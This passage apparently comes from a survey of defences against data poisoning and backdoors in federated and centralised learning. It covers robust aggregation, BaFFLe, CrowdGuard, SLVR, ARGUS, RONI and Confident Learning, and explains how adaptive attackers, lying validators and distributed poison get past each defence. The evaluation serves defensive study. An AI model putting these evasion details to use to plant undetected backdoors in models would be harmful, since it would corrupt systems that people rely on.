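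FLTrust has the same weakness, and the versions that hide updates, RFLPA and ByzSFL, make it worse. They send the reference to every client, so the attacker knows exactly which direction gets a high trust score. Suppose 90 honest clients have varied data and score only 0.2 each, while 10 attackers choose updates at 45 degrees to the reference and score 0.71 each. The attackers then have 7.1 of the total score of 25.1, so 10 per cent of the clients get 28 per cent of the weight.

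Kasyap and colleagues tested Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust against a backdoor attack and an attack designed for the trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, accuracy began at about 90 per cent and hardly fell when up to 40 per cent of clients were malicious. This is good evidence that encryption did not weaken the rules, but ordinary accuracy doesn't measure whether the backdoor succeeded.

### Honest clients that look like outliers

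With non-IID data, robust rules also remove honest contributions. Suppose that 80 of 100 honest clients send 0 for some parameter, and that the other 20, who write in a less common language, send 10. The mean is 2, but the median, the mean after trimming 20 values from each end, and the value Krum picks are all 0. The model never learns the second language because these rules exclude the same 20 clients' updates in every round.

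Average accuracy may hide the damage. If accuracy falls from 80 to 40 per cent for one client in twenty and is unchanged for the rest, the average drops by only two points. Lesaignoux and colleagues measured honest clients' accuracy on two datasets in which clients differ, but they report averages rather than results for the clients that the filter rejected. They acknowledge that setting the threshold at the average cosine can exclude up to half of the honest clients when nobody is attacking. The appendix describes a test for whether the clients really form two groups, but it requires a more demanding proof. Their protocol can also weight each accepted update by $1/(1-c)$, where $c$ is its cosine. An update with a cosine of 0.99 then counts ten times as much as one with 0.9, which puts unusual honest clients at a further disadvantage.

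With FLTrust, whether this problem occurs depends on the root dataset. Mai and colleagues suggest that about 200 examples are enough, and their convergence guarantee requires these examples to represent the overall training data. If the examples are all in the more common language, clients whose data is in the other language may get low or zero trust scores.

In 2020, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed a remedy called bucketing. The server puts the updates into small random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. In the example with two languages, suppose the server forms 20 buckets of five clients. A bucket with $k$ minority clients then averages $2k$. About a third of the buckets contain no minority client and average 0, about 40 per cent contain one and average 2, and the rest average 4 or more. The median of the bucket averages is therefore usually 2,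 the same as the mean of all 100 clients. Buckets of two would not have helped, because 64 per cent of them would contain no minority client and the median would remain 0.

Averaging updates in buckets makes the honest inputs more alike, but it also lets one attacker corrupt a whole bucket's average. Ten malicious clients among 100 are far too few to control an ordinary median. But if each lands in a different bucket of five, they corrupt ten of the 20 buckets, and the median is no longer safe. Larger buckets therefore protect unusual honest clients better but tolerate fewer attackers.

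Bucketing needs only the total of each bucket, which secure aggregation can provide. A server that compares group sums to preserve privacy therefore also gives honest minorities some protection. It still can't distinguish 20 attackers who send the same updates as 20 honest clients with unusual data, because any rule that only compares updates has to treat the two groups alike.

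## Testing updates on other participants' private data

Testing updates on suitable data can distinguish honest clients with unusual data from attackers. If 20 honest clients write in a less common language, their updates improve the model in that language, and anyone who holds text in it can measure the improvement, whereas updates from 20 attackers improve the model for nobody else. The server seldom has suitable text, but some of the clients do. In cross-client validation, clients test a model or an update on their own private data, and the server uses the results to help decide whether to accept it.

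When one client's update is tested on another client's private data, the validating client must not be able to read the update, and the server must not be able to read the validating client's data. Testing also gives malicious clients a new way to interfere, because they can lie about the result.

### Voting on the combined model

*BaFFLe* leaves secure aggregation unchanged and tests only the resulting model. In each round, the server builds a new model from the sum of the updates and sends it to ten randomly chosen clients. Each of these validators runs the model on its own data and votes for or against it. If at least $q$ vote against it, the server discards the new model and goes back to the previous one.

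The validators look for a sudden change in the kinds of mistakes the model makes. Each of them also receives the most recently accepted models. For two consecutive models $f$ and $f'$ and every class $y$, the validator computes

$$v^{\text{from}}_y = e^{\text{from}}_y(f) - e^{\text{from}}_y(f'), \qquad v^{\text{to}}_y = e^{\text{to}}_y(f) - e^{\text{to}}_y(f').$$

Here $e^{\text{from}}_y$ is the share of the validator's examples that belong to class $y$ but that the model gets wrong, and $e^{\text{to}}_y$ is the share that the model wrongly assigns to $y$. Suppose a validator has 200 photographs. The old model mistakes 4 of them for birds, and the new one mistakes 14. Then $v^{\text{to}}$ for birds is 0.02 − 0.07 = −0.05, which stands out if this error share changed by only 0.01 in earlier rounds.

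With ten classes, each step from one model to the next becomes a point with 20 coordinates. The validator compares the newest point with earlier ones using the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is relative to its nearest neighbours. A value near 1 is normal. The validator votes against the new model if the value is higher than the average for recently accepted steps.

The experiments used 100 clients for CIFAR-10 and 3,550 for FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. A single attacker used model replacement to make the CIFAR-10 model label cars in front of a striped background as birds, and to make the FEMNIST model mistake one whole class for another. No validator held any examples of the backdoor. With a history of 20 steps and a quorum of five votes, the validators caught every attack on both datasets. They wrongly rejected 2 to 3 per cent of the clean rounds on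 CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST. When the server tested the model alone, on a share of the data reserved for it, it wrongly rejected 11 to 19 per cent of the clean rounds on CIFAR-10, so the variety in the clients' data substantially reduced wrong rejections.

The 2020 claim of up to 100 per cent detection with under 5 per cent false positives was based on these figures. They come from at most 15 attacks for each setting and depend on the length of the history. The validators missed every attack on FEMNIST when the history was 10 steps instead of 20, and between 20 and 60 per cent of attacks on CIFAR-10 when it was 30. An operator who has never seen an attack on its own system would struggle to choose the right length.

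*BaFFLe* also tests an adaptive attacker that adjusts its model until it passes the validators' test on the attacker's own data. Clients and server voting together still caught all of these attacks on CIFAR-10, while the server alone missed a third of them in two of three settings. Most of the extra traffic comes from sending validators the history of past models. With models of about 10 megabytes, each validator downloads roughly 200 megabytes, although compression could reduce this to about 20.

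Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) later got a much worse result for BaFFLe in *CrowdGuard*. They used Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack that penalises abnormal-looking updates during training, and the backdoor reached 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 despite the defence. They were testing a competitor to their own method, and they used a less mature model. They allowed 30 clean rounds starting from round 100, whereas the early-training test in *BaFFLe* switched the defence on at round 530, when the model's errors had begun to settle. This may explain part of the failure, but the result still shows that the defence can fail against an attack already known when BaFFLe was published.

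Validators who see only the combined model can't single out the poisoner, so each rejection still costs a whole round of honest updates.

### Inspecting each model inside an enclave

CrowdGuard inspects every client's model separately, so the server can remove the poisoned ones and keep the rest. It protects the models with enclaves on the server and on the clients' machines. Each side first checks the fingerprint of the code in the other's enclave. The clients then train their models and send them encrypted to the server's enclave, which distributes all of them to the clients' enclaves. Each client's enclave runs the models on that client's private data and releases only its votes on which models are poisoned. Clients can't read each other's models, and the server never receives their data.

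A backdoored model can label every ordinary picture correctly. Rieger and colleagues argue that it must still differ inside, because some of its neurons have to respond to the trigger. They therefore compare the outputs of all the network's layers as well as its final answers. For each picture and each layer, the enclave measures the distance $d_i$ between the output of client $i$'s model and that of the global model from which the round started. It divides this by $d_j$, the same distance for the validator's own model, which the validator presumes honest. The result for each picture is

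$$h_i = \operatorname{sign}(r_i - 1)\,(r_i - 1)^2, \qquad r_i = \frac{d_i}{d_j}.$$

Suppose the validator's own model is at distance 0.20, another honest model at 0.22 and a poisoned one at 0.30. The ratios are 1.1 and 1.5, so $h$ is 0.01 for the other honest model and 0.25 for the poisoned one. The poisoned model's distance is only about a third larger than the other honest model's, but its $h$ is 25 times as large. The enclave averages these values for each class and does the calculation twice, once with ordinary distance and once with the angle between outputs.

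It then reduces each model's values to one number using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the models differ most. If all models are honest, these numbers should scatter about equally on both sides of the median. The enclave checks this with statistical tests for the average, spread and overall shape, and also looks for outliers. If the two sides differ, it splits the models into two clusters, removes the smaller one and tests again. Repeating this lets it find several backdoors in one round.

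The main test had 20 clients, nine of them malicious, each holding mostly pictures of one or two kinds. One round of training on CIFAR-10 gave these results:

| Defence | Backdoor accuracy | Accuracy on the main task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 61.5% |
| Krum | 100% | 63.8% |
| Median | 0% | 10.0% |
| Clients test models by accuracy (Zhao and colleagues) | 100% | 61.2% |
| CrowdGuard | 0% | 62.0% |

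The median had done well in Lesaignoux and colleagues' tests, but here it left the model no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes. When clients differ this much, the median value of a parameter may be of no use to any of them.

CrowdGuard removed all the poisoned models and kept all the honest ones in nearly every setting. These settings included 49 malicious clients among 100, ten clients who each held a different single class, three kinds of trigger, and attackers who trained their models to stay close to the global one. The exception was the first round, when the model was randomly initialised. Rieger and colleagues write that CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, although the error rates in their results table imply that it rejected every one. They add that a backdoor planted this early had no effect.

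The method scored perfectly in almost every test, so the results give little idea of where it begins to fail. All the tests used CIFAR-10 or MNIST. The claim that a backdoor must show in some layer is argued and supported by experiments, but not proved. An attacker who could keep every layer's outputs normal on ordinary pictures would pass the test.

Validating 20 models took an average of 29.5 seconds inside an enclave, compared with 18.1 seconds on the same processor without one and 12.8 seconds with a graphics card. Network traffic is harder to reduce. When every client validates every model, 20 clients need about 400 model transfers per round and 1,000 clients need about a million. The design therefore suits a group of hospitals better than a network of phones. It also has the weaknesses of enclaves, and Rieger and colleagues exclude hardware attacks from their threat model.

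### Scoring hidden updates on hidden data

*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) replaces the enclaves with multi-party computation. Each client splits its update and a small random sample of its training data into secret shares, which it sends to a few servers (three in the implementation). The servers jointly run the hidden model on the hidden data without learning either.

Client $i$'s score on client $j$'s data is the change in accuracy that its update brings about:

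$$\text{score}_i^j = \text{Acc}(w_t + \Delta_i,\, D_j) - \text{Acc}(w_t,\, D_j).$$

If the global model $w_t$ gets 80 per cent of the sample $D_j$ right and the updated model gets 83 per cent, the score is 0.03. An update that makes the model worse on this sample has a negative score.

Since client $j$ may have supplied false data, the servers use several samples. If they expect $m$ malicious clients among $n$, they pick a random committee of $2m+1$ clients for each update, so that honest clients always form the majority. They sort the committee's scores, drop the $m/2$ lowest and the $m/2$ highest, and average the remaining $m+1$:

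$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{m+1} \sum_{k=m/2+1}^{3m/2+1} \text{score}_i^{(k)},$$

where $\text{score}_i^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest. They keep the updates with the highest scores, a fraction $1 - m/n$ of the total. With 100 clients and ten expected attackers, the committees have 21 members, 11 scores count, and 90 updates survive.

A surviving update must also pass a norm check, which the formal description sets at no more than 1.5 times the median norm. This check helps most early in training, when accuracy still fluctuates. The servers multiply each update by a hidden 1 or 0, depending on whether it passed, and reveal only the sum. They never learn the scores or which updates they left out. Because only a fixed number of updates can survive, the servers discard ten in every round even if nobody is attacking.

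Choi and colleagues compared SLVR with four simpler checks, using 100 clients with varied data, ten of them malicious. Three ordinary attacks, which added noise, reversed the updates or swapped labels, hardly separated the methods. On CIFAR-10, every method ended with an accuracy between 77 and 80 per cent under all three. They then designed an attack for each defence, with these accuracies after 500 rounds:

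| Check | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm limit based on the median length | 88.3% | 70.9% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Norm limit based on public data | 45.4% | 58.3% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| Maximum distance from a public reference | 96.5% | 79.8% | 30.8% | 29.1% |
| Cosine similarity | 86.3% | 71.4% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| SLVR, scoring accuracy | 97.4% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |
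| SLVR, scoring confidence | 97.0% | 83.2% | 85.5% | 73.5% |

To exploit the norm limits, all ten attackers send the same update, opposite to the direction of training and as large as the limit allows. Together they can push the average back by up to a tenth of the limit in every round. This steady push can outweigh the honest updates, which partly cancel one another because the clients' data differ. The malicious updates pass a norm check, but they make the model get more examples wrong, which validators can detect by testing it on their own data.

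The comparison leaves out the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, so it doesn't show whether SLVR does better than those rules, which also use more than an update's length. The attack on SLVR was also weaker than it might have been. The attackers looked for the largest harmful step that would keep their model in the top half by accuracy, as estimated on their own data, although SLVR accepts the top 90 per cent. Choi and colleagues call the result an empirical lower bound on robustness because they gave malicious validators the false scores they prove to be most harmful. But they chose the harmful updates by a rule of thumb, and more harmful ones may exist.

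The confidence version replaces accuracy with the average probability that the updated model assigns to its most likely answer. It needs no labels and takes about half as long, because the servers don't have to run the old model for comparison. But a model can be confident and wrong, and an attacker can raise a classifier's confidence without changing its answers by scaling up the last layer as far as the limit on the update's length allows. The attack that Choi and colleagues describe does not use this method.

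SLVR can also adapt when the data change. In one experiment, 100 clients trained on MNIST, and every 250 rounds 20 of them switched to photographs of house numbers. The new data produced much longer updates, so the norm and distance checks rejected every update from these clients. SLVR accepted enough of them for the model to learn both kinds of digit. For this test, however, Choi and colleagues switched off SLVR's own norm check, which is part of the version they recommend against attacks but would also have rejected the longer updates.

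Secure computation makes the method slow. Choi and colleagues measured it with 10 and 20 clients and only ten validation examples per client, running all three servers on one laptop. The following times are for one round with 20 clients:

| Step | Small network (60,000 parameters), fast link | Small network, slow link | ResNet-18 (11 million parameters), fast link | ResNet-18, slow link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
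| Norm check | 1.8 s | 8.9 s | 370 s | 818 s |
| Accuracy check | 20 s | 175 s | 429 s | 3,471 s |
| Selection | 2.7 s | 24 s | 2.7 s | 24 s |

The fast link simulates a local network, and the slow one an internet connection. At 3,471 seconds per round, the accuracy check alone would take about 20 days over 500 rounds. With 20 clients and committees of five, the servers test 100 pairs of update and dataset, while 100 clients with committees of 21 need 2,100 tests. Linear extrapolation from the measured times for 10 and 20 clients gives a rough estimate of 12 hours per round for ResNet-18 with 100 clients over the slow link. Running the tests in parallel on more machines would reduce this time. However, the measurements leave out preparatory work and assume that the servers follow the protocol. Protecting against servers that cheat would take longer.

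SLVR also weakens one of the original attractions of federated learning, that data stay with their owners. If two of the three servers collude, they can reconstruct both the clients' updates and the training examples in the validation samples.

### When validators lie

A dishonest validator can vote to accept a poisoned model or reject a clean one. BaFFLe limits the effect of such votes by rejecting a model only when a quorum of validators votes against it. With ten validators and a quorum of five, four dishonest validators can't reject a clean model by themselves, but one mistaken vote from an honest validator would be enough to reject it. If the same four vote to accept a poisoned model, five of the six honest validators must detect the poisoning for the model to be rejected.

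In the adaptive tests in *BaFFLe*, only five of ten honest validators voted to reject some attacks. If two of those five had lied, the poisoned model would have passed. A lower quorum catches more poisoning but makes it easier to sabotage training. If a fifth of all clients are malicious and the server picks ten validators at random from a large pool, five or more of the ten will be malicious in about 3 per cent of rounds, and they can then discard the round however the honest validators vote. If a tenth of clients are malicious, this happens in about 0.16 per cent of rounds.

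CrowdGuard's enclaves guarantee that the right program runs, but a client can still lie by feeding it false data. With nine liars among 20 clients, a simple majority vote would be fragile, because one mistake by an honest client would leave only ten votes against a poisoned model. Rieger and colleagues therefore have the server group the clients' complete lists of votes into two clusters and drop the smaller one, which removes liars who voted very differently from the majority. The server then adopts the most common list in the larger cluster. This works if more than half the clients are honest and enough of them agree exactly.

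In the worst case for SLVR, malicious committee members give malicious updates a score of 1 and honest updates a score of −1. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, a committee of 21 contains 2.1 malicious clients on average and no more than five in 99.5 per cent of cases. In those cases, discarding the five highest and five lowest scores removes every false score of this kind.

The liars still have a small influence, because each false high score is trimmed in place of an honest one, which then stays in the average. Suppose a committee has two liars, and the 19 honest scores run from −0.09 to 0.09 in steps of 0.01, with an average of 0. If both liars report 1, the trimming removes their scores along with the three highest and five lowest honest scores. The remaining scores run from −0.04 to 0.06 and average 0.01. If both report −1, the average is −0.01. A shift of one percentage point matters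 little early in training, but it can change which updates the servers keep later, when honest updates bring only small improvements.

About one committee in 190 has six or more liars. With 100 committees in a round, that happens about every other round. With six liars, one false score survives the trimming and moves the average by about 1/11, or nine percentage points, which is enough to raise a harmful update above most honest ones or push an honest one far down. Most of these committees judge honest clients, because honest clients outnumber malicious ones. A malicious client is judged by a committee with six or more liars only about once in 19 rounds.

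An honest majority on the committee therefore doesn't guarantee a correct score. If all ten malicious clients sat on one committee, five false scores would remain among the 11 that count. Random selection makes this extremely unlikely, but only if the server has a good estimate of the number of attackers. If the server planned for ten attackers and there are 20, about a fifth of the committees have more than five malicious members.

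Trimming also removes truthful scores that are unusual. In the example with two languages, a committee of 21 contains on average 4.2 clients who write in the less common one. They give high scores to an update that helps their language, while everyone else may give it slightly negative scores. About four in five committees have no more than five of these minority clients, so trimming can remove all their high scores and leave only scores from clients the update doesn't help. SLVR still discards only ten updates, so at least ten of the 20 minority clients pass the accuracy check in each round. This may also be why SLVR could learn from the clients who switched to house numbers.

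### Backdoors that no validator can trigger

Choi and colleagues tested SLVR only against attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, which is what the score measures, and not against backdoors. They mention backdoors only as something lying validators might hide in their data to help malicious updates score well.

An accuracy test can miss a backdoor completely. As with the test set that had hardly any green cars, a validator with no pictures of striped-background cars will find the attacker's model as good as an honest one. The attacker can even make its model slightly better than an honest one by training carefully on its ordinary data. In the method by Zhao and colleagues in the table above, clients also test individual models by their accuracy on private data, and the backdoor worked every time.

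A single validator whose data contains the trigger may not help. Suppose one client in 100 has photographs of striped-background cars. It has about a one-in-five chance of sitting on a given committee of 21, and a random sample of ten of its pictures may include none of these cars. If the sample includes some, the client reports a lower score than the others, and SLVR discards that score as one of the five lowest. Under BaFFLe's quorum of five, the client's vote against the model would also have no effect, because both rules prevent a few validators, honest or not, from deciding the outcome.

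*BaFFLe* responds that validators don't need the trigger to detect a backdoor, because the backdoor has side effects. A network trained to classify some cars as birds may start to misclassify other cars, or other things, as birds. The attacker can correct these side effects on its own data but can't check the data of thousands of other participants. The experiments partly support this, since the validators' votes exposed the attacks even though no validator held backdoor examples. In the adaptive tests, a model that looked clean on the attacker's data usually looked suspicious to at least five validators.

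The support is weaker than it may seem. The handwriting attack relabelled a whole class, so any validator with examples of that class could see the damage. The test on photographs used a feature that occurs naturally, and *BaFFLe* only conjectures that an adapted check would find other kinds of backdoor. A backdoor triggered by a pixel pattern that never occurs in real pictures should require fewer changes to the model's ordinary behaviour. The later test by Rieger and colleagues also suggests that an attacker can suppress a backdoor's side effects well enough to avoid detection.

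The attacks in *BaFFLe* also planted the whole backdoor in a single round. Lycklama and colleagues' attackers took up to 500 rounds and stayed within a norm bound throughout. A validator that compares each change with the last 20 would probably miss such an attack, because each step would be small and the earlier steps would already be part of the history it treats as normal.

CrowdGuard examines hidden layers, which is a reasonable response because it gives the attacker more to disguise. It depends on enclaves because it must inspect each model separately. SLVR could in principle compute the same statistics on secret shares, but its simple accuracy test is already slow.

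### Neighbours that compare what they find

In decentralised learning, which uses no server, each participant repeatedly sends its model to a few neighbours and averages the models it receives with its own. A backdoor spreads through this averaging. In *Your Neighbors Know*, Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) found that with one attacker among 16 participants, the backdoor worked more than 60 per cent of the time on average across the honest models, and eventually more than 80 per cent of the time among the attacker's direct neighbours.

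In the ARGUS defence, each participant tries to reconstruct a trigger from every model it receives, so detection does not depend on a trigger appearing in somebody's data. For each class, the participant searches for a small patch of pixels that makes the model assign pictures of other things to that class. The search starts from the pixels to which the model's output is most sensitive and adjusts them step by step. If the resulting patch fools the model often enough on the participant's own pictures, the participant flags the model.

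With non-IID data, this produces many false alarms. An honest neighbour whose pictures are mostly cats sends a model biased towards cats, and a small patch may be enough to make that model classify other pictures as cats. When participants acted only on their own suspicions, they rejected more than 80 per cent of all updates in the setting with the most varied data. The backdoor disappeared, but accuracy was 13 points lower than with an ideal defence that knows the attackers.

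ARGUS therefore has the participant ask the sender's other neighbours for the patches they reconstructed. If the model contains a real backdoor, these should all be roughly the same. Patches from false alarms depend on each participant's own pictures and look like unrelated noise. The participant rejects the model only if enough of the others return a patch similar to its own. Biswas and colleagues set the required similarity before training by generating 10,000 pairs of random patches and measuring how similar they were by chance. For CIFAR-10, this gave a threshold of 0.42 on a standard measure of image similarity. With these comparisons, the rejection rate fell from 82 to 14 per cent, about the same as for the ideal defence.

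In the main tests, two of the 16 participants were malicious, and everyone had three neighbours. The trigger was a small square in the corner of the picture. Each entry gives the backdoor's success rate, followed by accuracy on clean pictures:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, very varied data | CIFAR-10, less varied data | FEMNIST | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% / 35.3% | 72.4% / 43.2% | 99.8% / 69.4% | 46.9% / 28.3% |
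| Multi-Krum | 17.8% / 41.5% | 15.1% / 47.4% | 0.0% / 73.2% | 0.0% / 37.3% |
| ARGUS | 6.9% / 45.6% | 1.7% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 72.8% | 0.0% / 43.3% |
| Ideal defence | 0.1% / 48.4% | 0.1% / 54.7% | 0.0% / 73.5% | 0.0% / 48.2% |

Multi-Krum, which only compares the models with one another, did as well on FEMNIST. It had an advantage in these tests because the attackers ignored the models they received, to preserve their backdoor, so their own models drifted away from everyone else's. The extra checks helped most where the data varied most, which is also where Multi-Krum had the most trouble.

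On CIFAR-10, participants using ARGUS accepted about 20 per cent of the poisoned models they received and rejected 1.1 per cent of the honest ones. Because of these errors, each participant keeps a record of its neighbours and permanently excludes one only after repeated confirmed rejections. Biswas and colleagues calculate that, if errors are independent from round to round, a participant has a less than 0.01 per cent chance of still having a given malicious neighbour after 50 rounds, and at most a 0.02 per cent chance of having excluded a given honest one. In practice the errors were somewhat correlated, but both probabilities stayed below 1 per cent with the measured correlations.

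Lying neighbours can protect an attacker by reporting that they found nothing, or try to frame an honest participant by sending an invented patch. If one confirmation is enough and an attacker has three neighbours, one of them also malicious, the two honest neighbours can still confirm each other's finding. To frame someone, a liar would have to send a patch that resembles one it has not seen, and the random patches that attackers sent in the tests would seldom do so. The guarantee requires every participant to have at least one more honest neighbour than the number of confirmations, which an attacker with many fake identities could prevent.

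Unlike the three designs with a server, ARGUS does not hide updates. Every participant reads its neighbours' full models and could use them to reconstruct training data. The search also works only for triggers added to a picture as a small patch. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover backdoors activated by what a picture shows, such as the green cars in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments.

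## Cross-validating subsets of the training data

An operator that holds all the training data in one place can test it directly before training the final model. The operator trains a model on one part of the data and measures the model's errors on another part. This is cross-validation, which statisticians normally use to estimate how well a model will do on new data.

In $k$-fold cross-validation, the operator shuffles the dataset $D$ and divides it into $k$ equal parts called folds, $F_1, \dots, F_k$. It trains $k$ models, each on all the folds but one, and tests each model on the fold it has not seen:

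$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{err}\big(A(D \setminus F_i),\, F_i\big).$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure and err is the share of examples that the model gets wrong.

### Random folds and contributor folds

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pictures, and an attacker has pasted a small yellow square onto 100 pictures of cars and labelled them as birds. With five random folds, each training set contains about 80 of these pictures and each held-out fold about 20. If 80 are enough for the model to learn to label pictures with a yellow square as birds, it will also label the 20 held-out pictures as birds. These answers match the attacker's labels, so the test counts them as correct and the backdoor doesn't raise the measured error. Even if the model had learned nothing about the square, 20 mistakes in a fold of 2,000 would raise the error by only one percentage point.

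The operator can avoid this by making each contributor's data a separate fold. Suppose 20 contributors supplied 500 pictures each, all 100 poisoned pictures came from one of them, and the normal error is 5 per cent. A model trained without that contributor's data has never seen the yellow square used as a trigger, so it gets about 20 of the contributor's 400 clean pictures wrong and calls nearly all of the 100 poisoned ones cars. That makes about 120 mistakes in 500, or about 24 per cent. With 500 pictures, chance alone moves the error by only about one percentage point either way, so this contributor stands out.

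The check fails if the attacker can spread the poison across contributors. If each of the 20 contributors supplies five poisoned pictures, leaving one contributor out still leaves 95 in the training data, and the model handles the five held-out pictures as the attacker wants. Two colluding contributors with 50 poisoned pictures each may be enough, because when one is left out, the other's pictures still teach the model the trigger. The operator could leave out every possible pair of contributors, but that requires training 190 models, and leaving out every group of five requires 15,504. If anyone can add to the pool under several names, the operator also doesn't know which examples came from the same person.

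An honest contributor can produce the same 24 per cent error. If 100 of its 500 messages are in a language that nobody else writes, a model trained without them will get most of them wrong. An operator with access to the pool can inspect the examples and see that the labels are right. Inspection doesn't help against clean-label attacks, however, because the poisoned examples also have correct labels. If a picture shows an aeroplane with a yellow square and has the label "aeroplane", a model trained without it may well classify it correctly, in which case the contributor's error stays at 5 per cent.

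Where contributors are unknown, the operator can split the data in other ways. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes Micromodels, a defence for network intrusion detectors. It trains a classifier on each of several non-overlapping segments of the training data and evaluates these classifiers on the training set. Splitting by time of arrival should help against poison that arrives in a short burst, but an attacker who adds a few examples every week contaminates every segment.

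### Rejection on negative impact

The operator can leave out some of the data and test how well the rest of the pool predicts it. The operator can also add data and check whether the model gets worse. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) applies this second test to single emails and calls it Reject On Negative Impact (RONI).

They were defending SpamBayes, a filter that learns from emails labelled as spam or legitimate and scores each word by how often it occurs in spam. In their dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The victim correctly labels these emails as spam, so the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. When the attack used 90,000 words from internet discussion groups and its emails made up 1 per cent of the training data, the filter misclassified 36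 per cent of legitimate mail.

To test an email $Q$, the operator

1. draws 20 random emails $T$ for training and 50 others $V$ for validation from the pool
2. trains one filter on $T$ and another on $T$ together with $Q$
3. counts the mistakes that each filter makes on $V$
4. repeats this with five random draws and averages the difference.

In symbols, if $m(f, V)$ is the number of mistakes that filter $f$ makes on $V$,

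$$\text{impact}(Q) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \Big[ m\big(A(T_i \cup \{Q\}),\, V_i\big) - m\big(A(T_i),\, V_i\big) \Big].$$

If adding $Q$ causes many more mistakes, the operator leaves it out of the training data. The training samples are small so that a single email makes a measurable difference. $Q$ is one of 21 emails here, and it would have far less influence among 10,000.

Nelson and colleagues tried the method on 120 ordinary spam emails and 105 dictionary-attack emails. It caught all the attack emails and wrongly flagged none of the others. Averaged over the random draws, adding an attack email to the training sample reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, compared with at most 4.4 for an ordinary spam email. They described the experiment as preliminary, and the gap between 4.4 and 6.8 may be narrower in a larger sample. The method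 also relies on most of the random draws being clean. If 1 per cent of the pool is already poisoned, about 18 per cent of the 20-email training samples contain an attack email, and adding another to those samples does less damage.

RONI did not work against a more selective attack. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of data poisoning, distinguishes indiscriminate attacks, which aim to raise the error on all inputs, from targeted attacks on particular inputs and from backdoors. The dictionary attack is indiscriminate. An example of a focused attack, which is targeted, is a contractor sending spam that contains a rival's name, products and staff to stop a customer from receiving the rival's bid. In tests by Nelson and colleagues, an attacker who guessed only 30 per cent of the words in the target email changed how the filter classified 60 per cent of the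 targets. RONI could not tell these attack emails from ordinary spam, because they affect a single future email and the validation sample may contain nothing similar. RONI misses backdoors for the same reason.

A targeted version of RONI measures the effect on the attacker's target instead of on a general validation set. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out that this requires the defender to know which inputs the attacker wants the model to misclassify. A company worried about attacks involving a particular email address or face might know this, but most operators don't.

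Both versions test one example at a time, and *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* warns that they may miss poison that does harm only in combination. Suppose a model learns a backdoor once it has seen about 50 examples with the trigger. Adding one such example to a clean sample would not create the backdoor, and removing one from a dataset that contains 100 would not prevent it, because 99 would remain. The operator would have to add or remove many of them at once, which requires already knowing which ones belong together.

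RONI also needs a lot of training for each decision. To test 50,000 pictures with five draws each, the operator would train 250,000 models in addition to the baselines. An image classifier trained on 20 pictures is also nearly useless. According to *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022), the method uses samples inefficiently and doesn't specify how to choose the subsets, although this choice affects how much poison such a test finds and how many false alarms it raises.

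### Finding wrong labels with out-of-fold predictions

$k$-fold cross-validation produces a prediction for every example from a model that was not trained on it. These out-of-fold predictions can reveal individual wrong labels with much less computation than RONI, because the operator trains only $k$ models in total. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) compares these predictions with the labels in the dataset.

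For each example $x$, the out-of-fold model gives a probability $\hat p_j(x)$ for every class $j$. The operator first calculates how confident the models usually are about each class. If $X_j$ is the set of examples labelled $j$, the threshold for that class is

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p_j(x).$$

An example labelled $i$ probably belongs to class $j$ if $\hat p_j(x) \ge t_j$. If several classes pass their thresholds, the operator takes the most probable one. The operator then builds a table whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the number of examples labelled $i$ that probably belong to $j$. The entries with $i \ne j$ count likely label errors.

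Suppose the thresholds are 0.9 for cats and 0.6 for dogs, because the models generally assign higher probabilities to cats. A picture labelled "cat" gets probabilities of 0.35 for cat and 0.65 for dog. Since 0.65 is above the dog threshold, the method counts the picture as a mislabelled dog. Another picture, labelled "dog", gets 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Cat is more probable, but 0.7 is below the cat threshold, so the method doesn't count the picture as an error. A simpler rule that always picks the most probable class would count it as mislabelled, even though the model may just be overconfident about cats.

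The operator then scales the table to match the number of examples with each label, to estimate how often each class is mistaken for each other class. It removes the likely errors and trains the final model on the rest, giving more weight to classes that have lost many examples. The probabilities have to come from held-out folds because a model is overconfident about examples it was trained on, and a large network can memorise a wrong label and then predict that label. The original experiments used four folds, according to *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023).

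Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were labelled as the broader class "projectile". They also found errors in MNIST, which people had presumed to be error-free. Their method did better than seven recent alternatives on versions of CIFAR with wrong labels.

This is useful against an attacker who swaps labels at random, since no model can learn a rule from random swaps and the out-of-fold predictions will contradict them. A backdoor is different because its wrong labels follow a rule. Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class and not on the individual example:

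$$p(\tilde y \mid y^*, x) = p(\tilde y \mid y^*),$$

where $\tilde y$ is the given label and $y^*$ the true one. They prove that, under further conditions on the models' predictions, the method finds label errors exactly. In the example with the yellow square, cars with the square are always labelled "bird" and cars without it almost never are, so the assumption fails. With random folds, the models will give a poisoned car a high probability of being a bird, and the method will count its label as correct.

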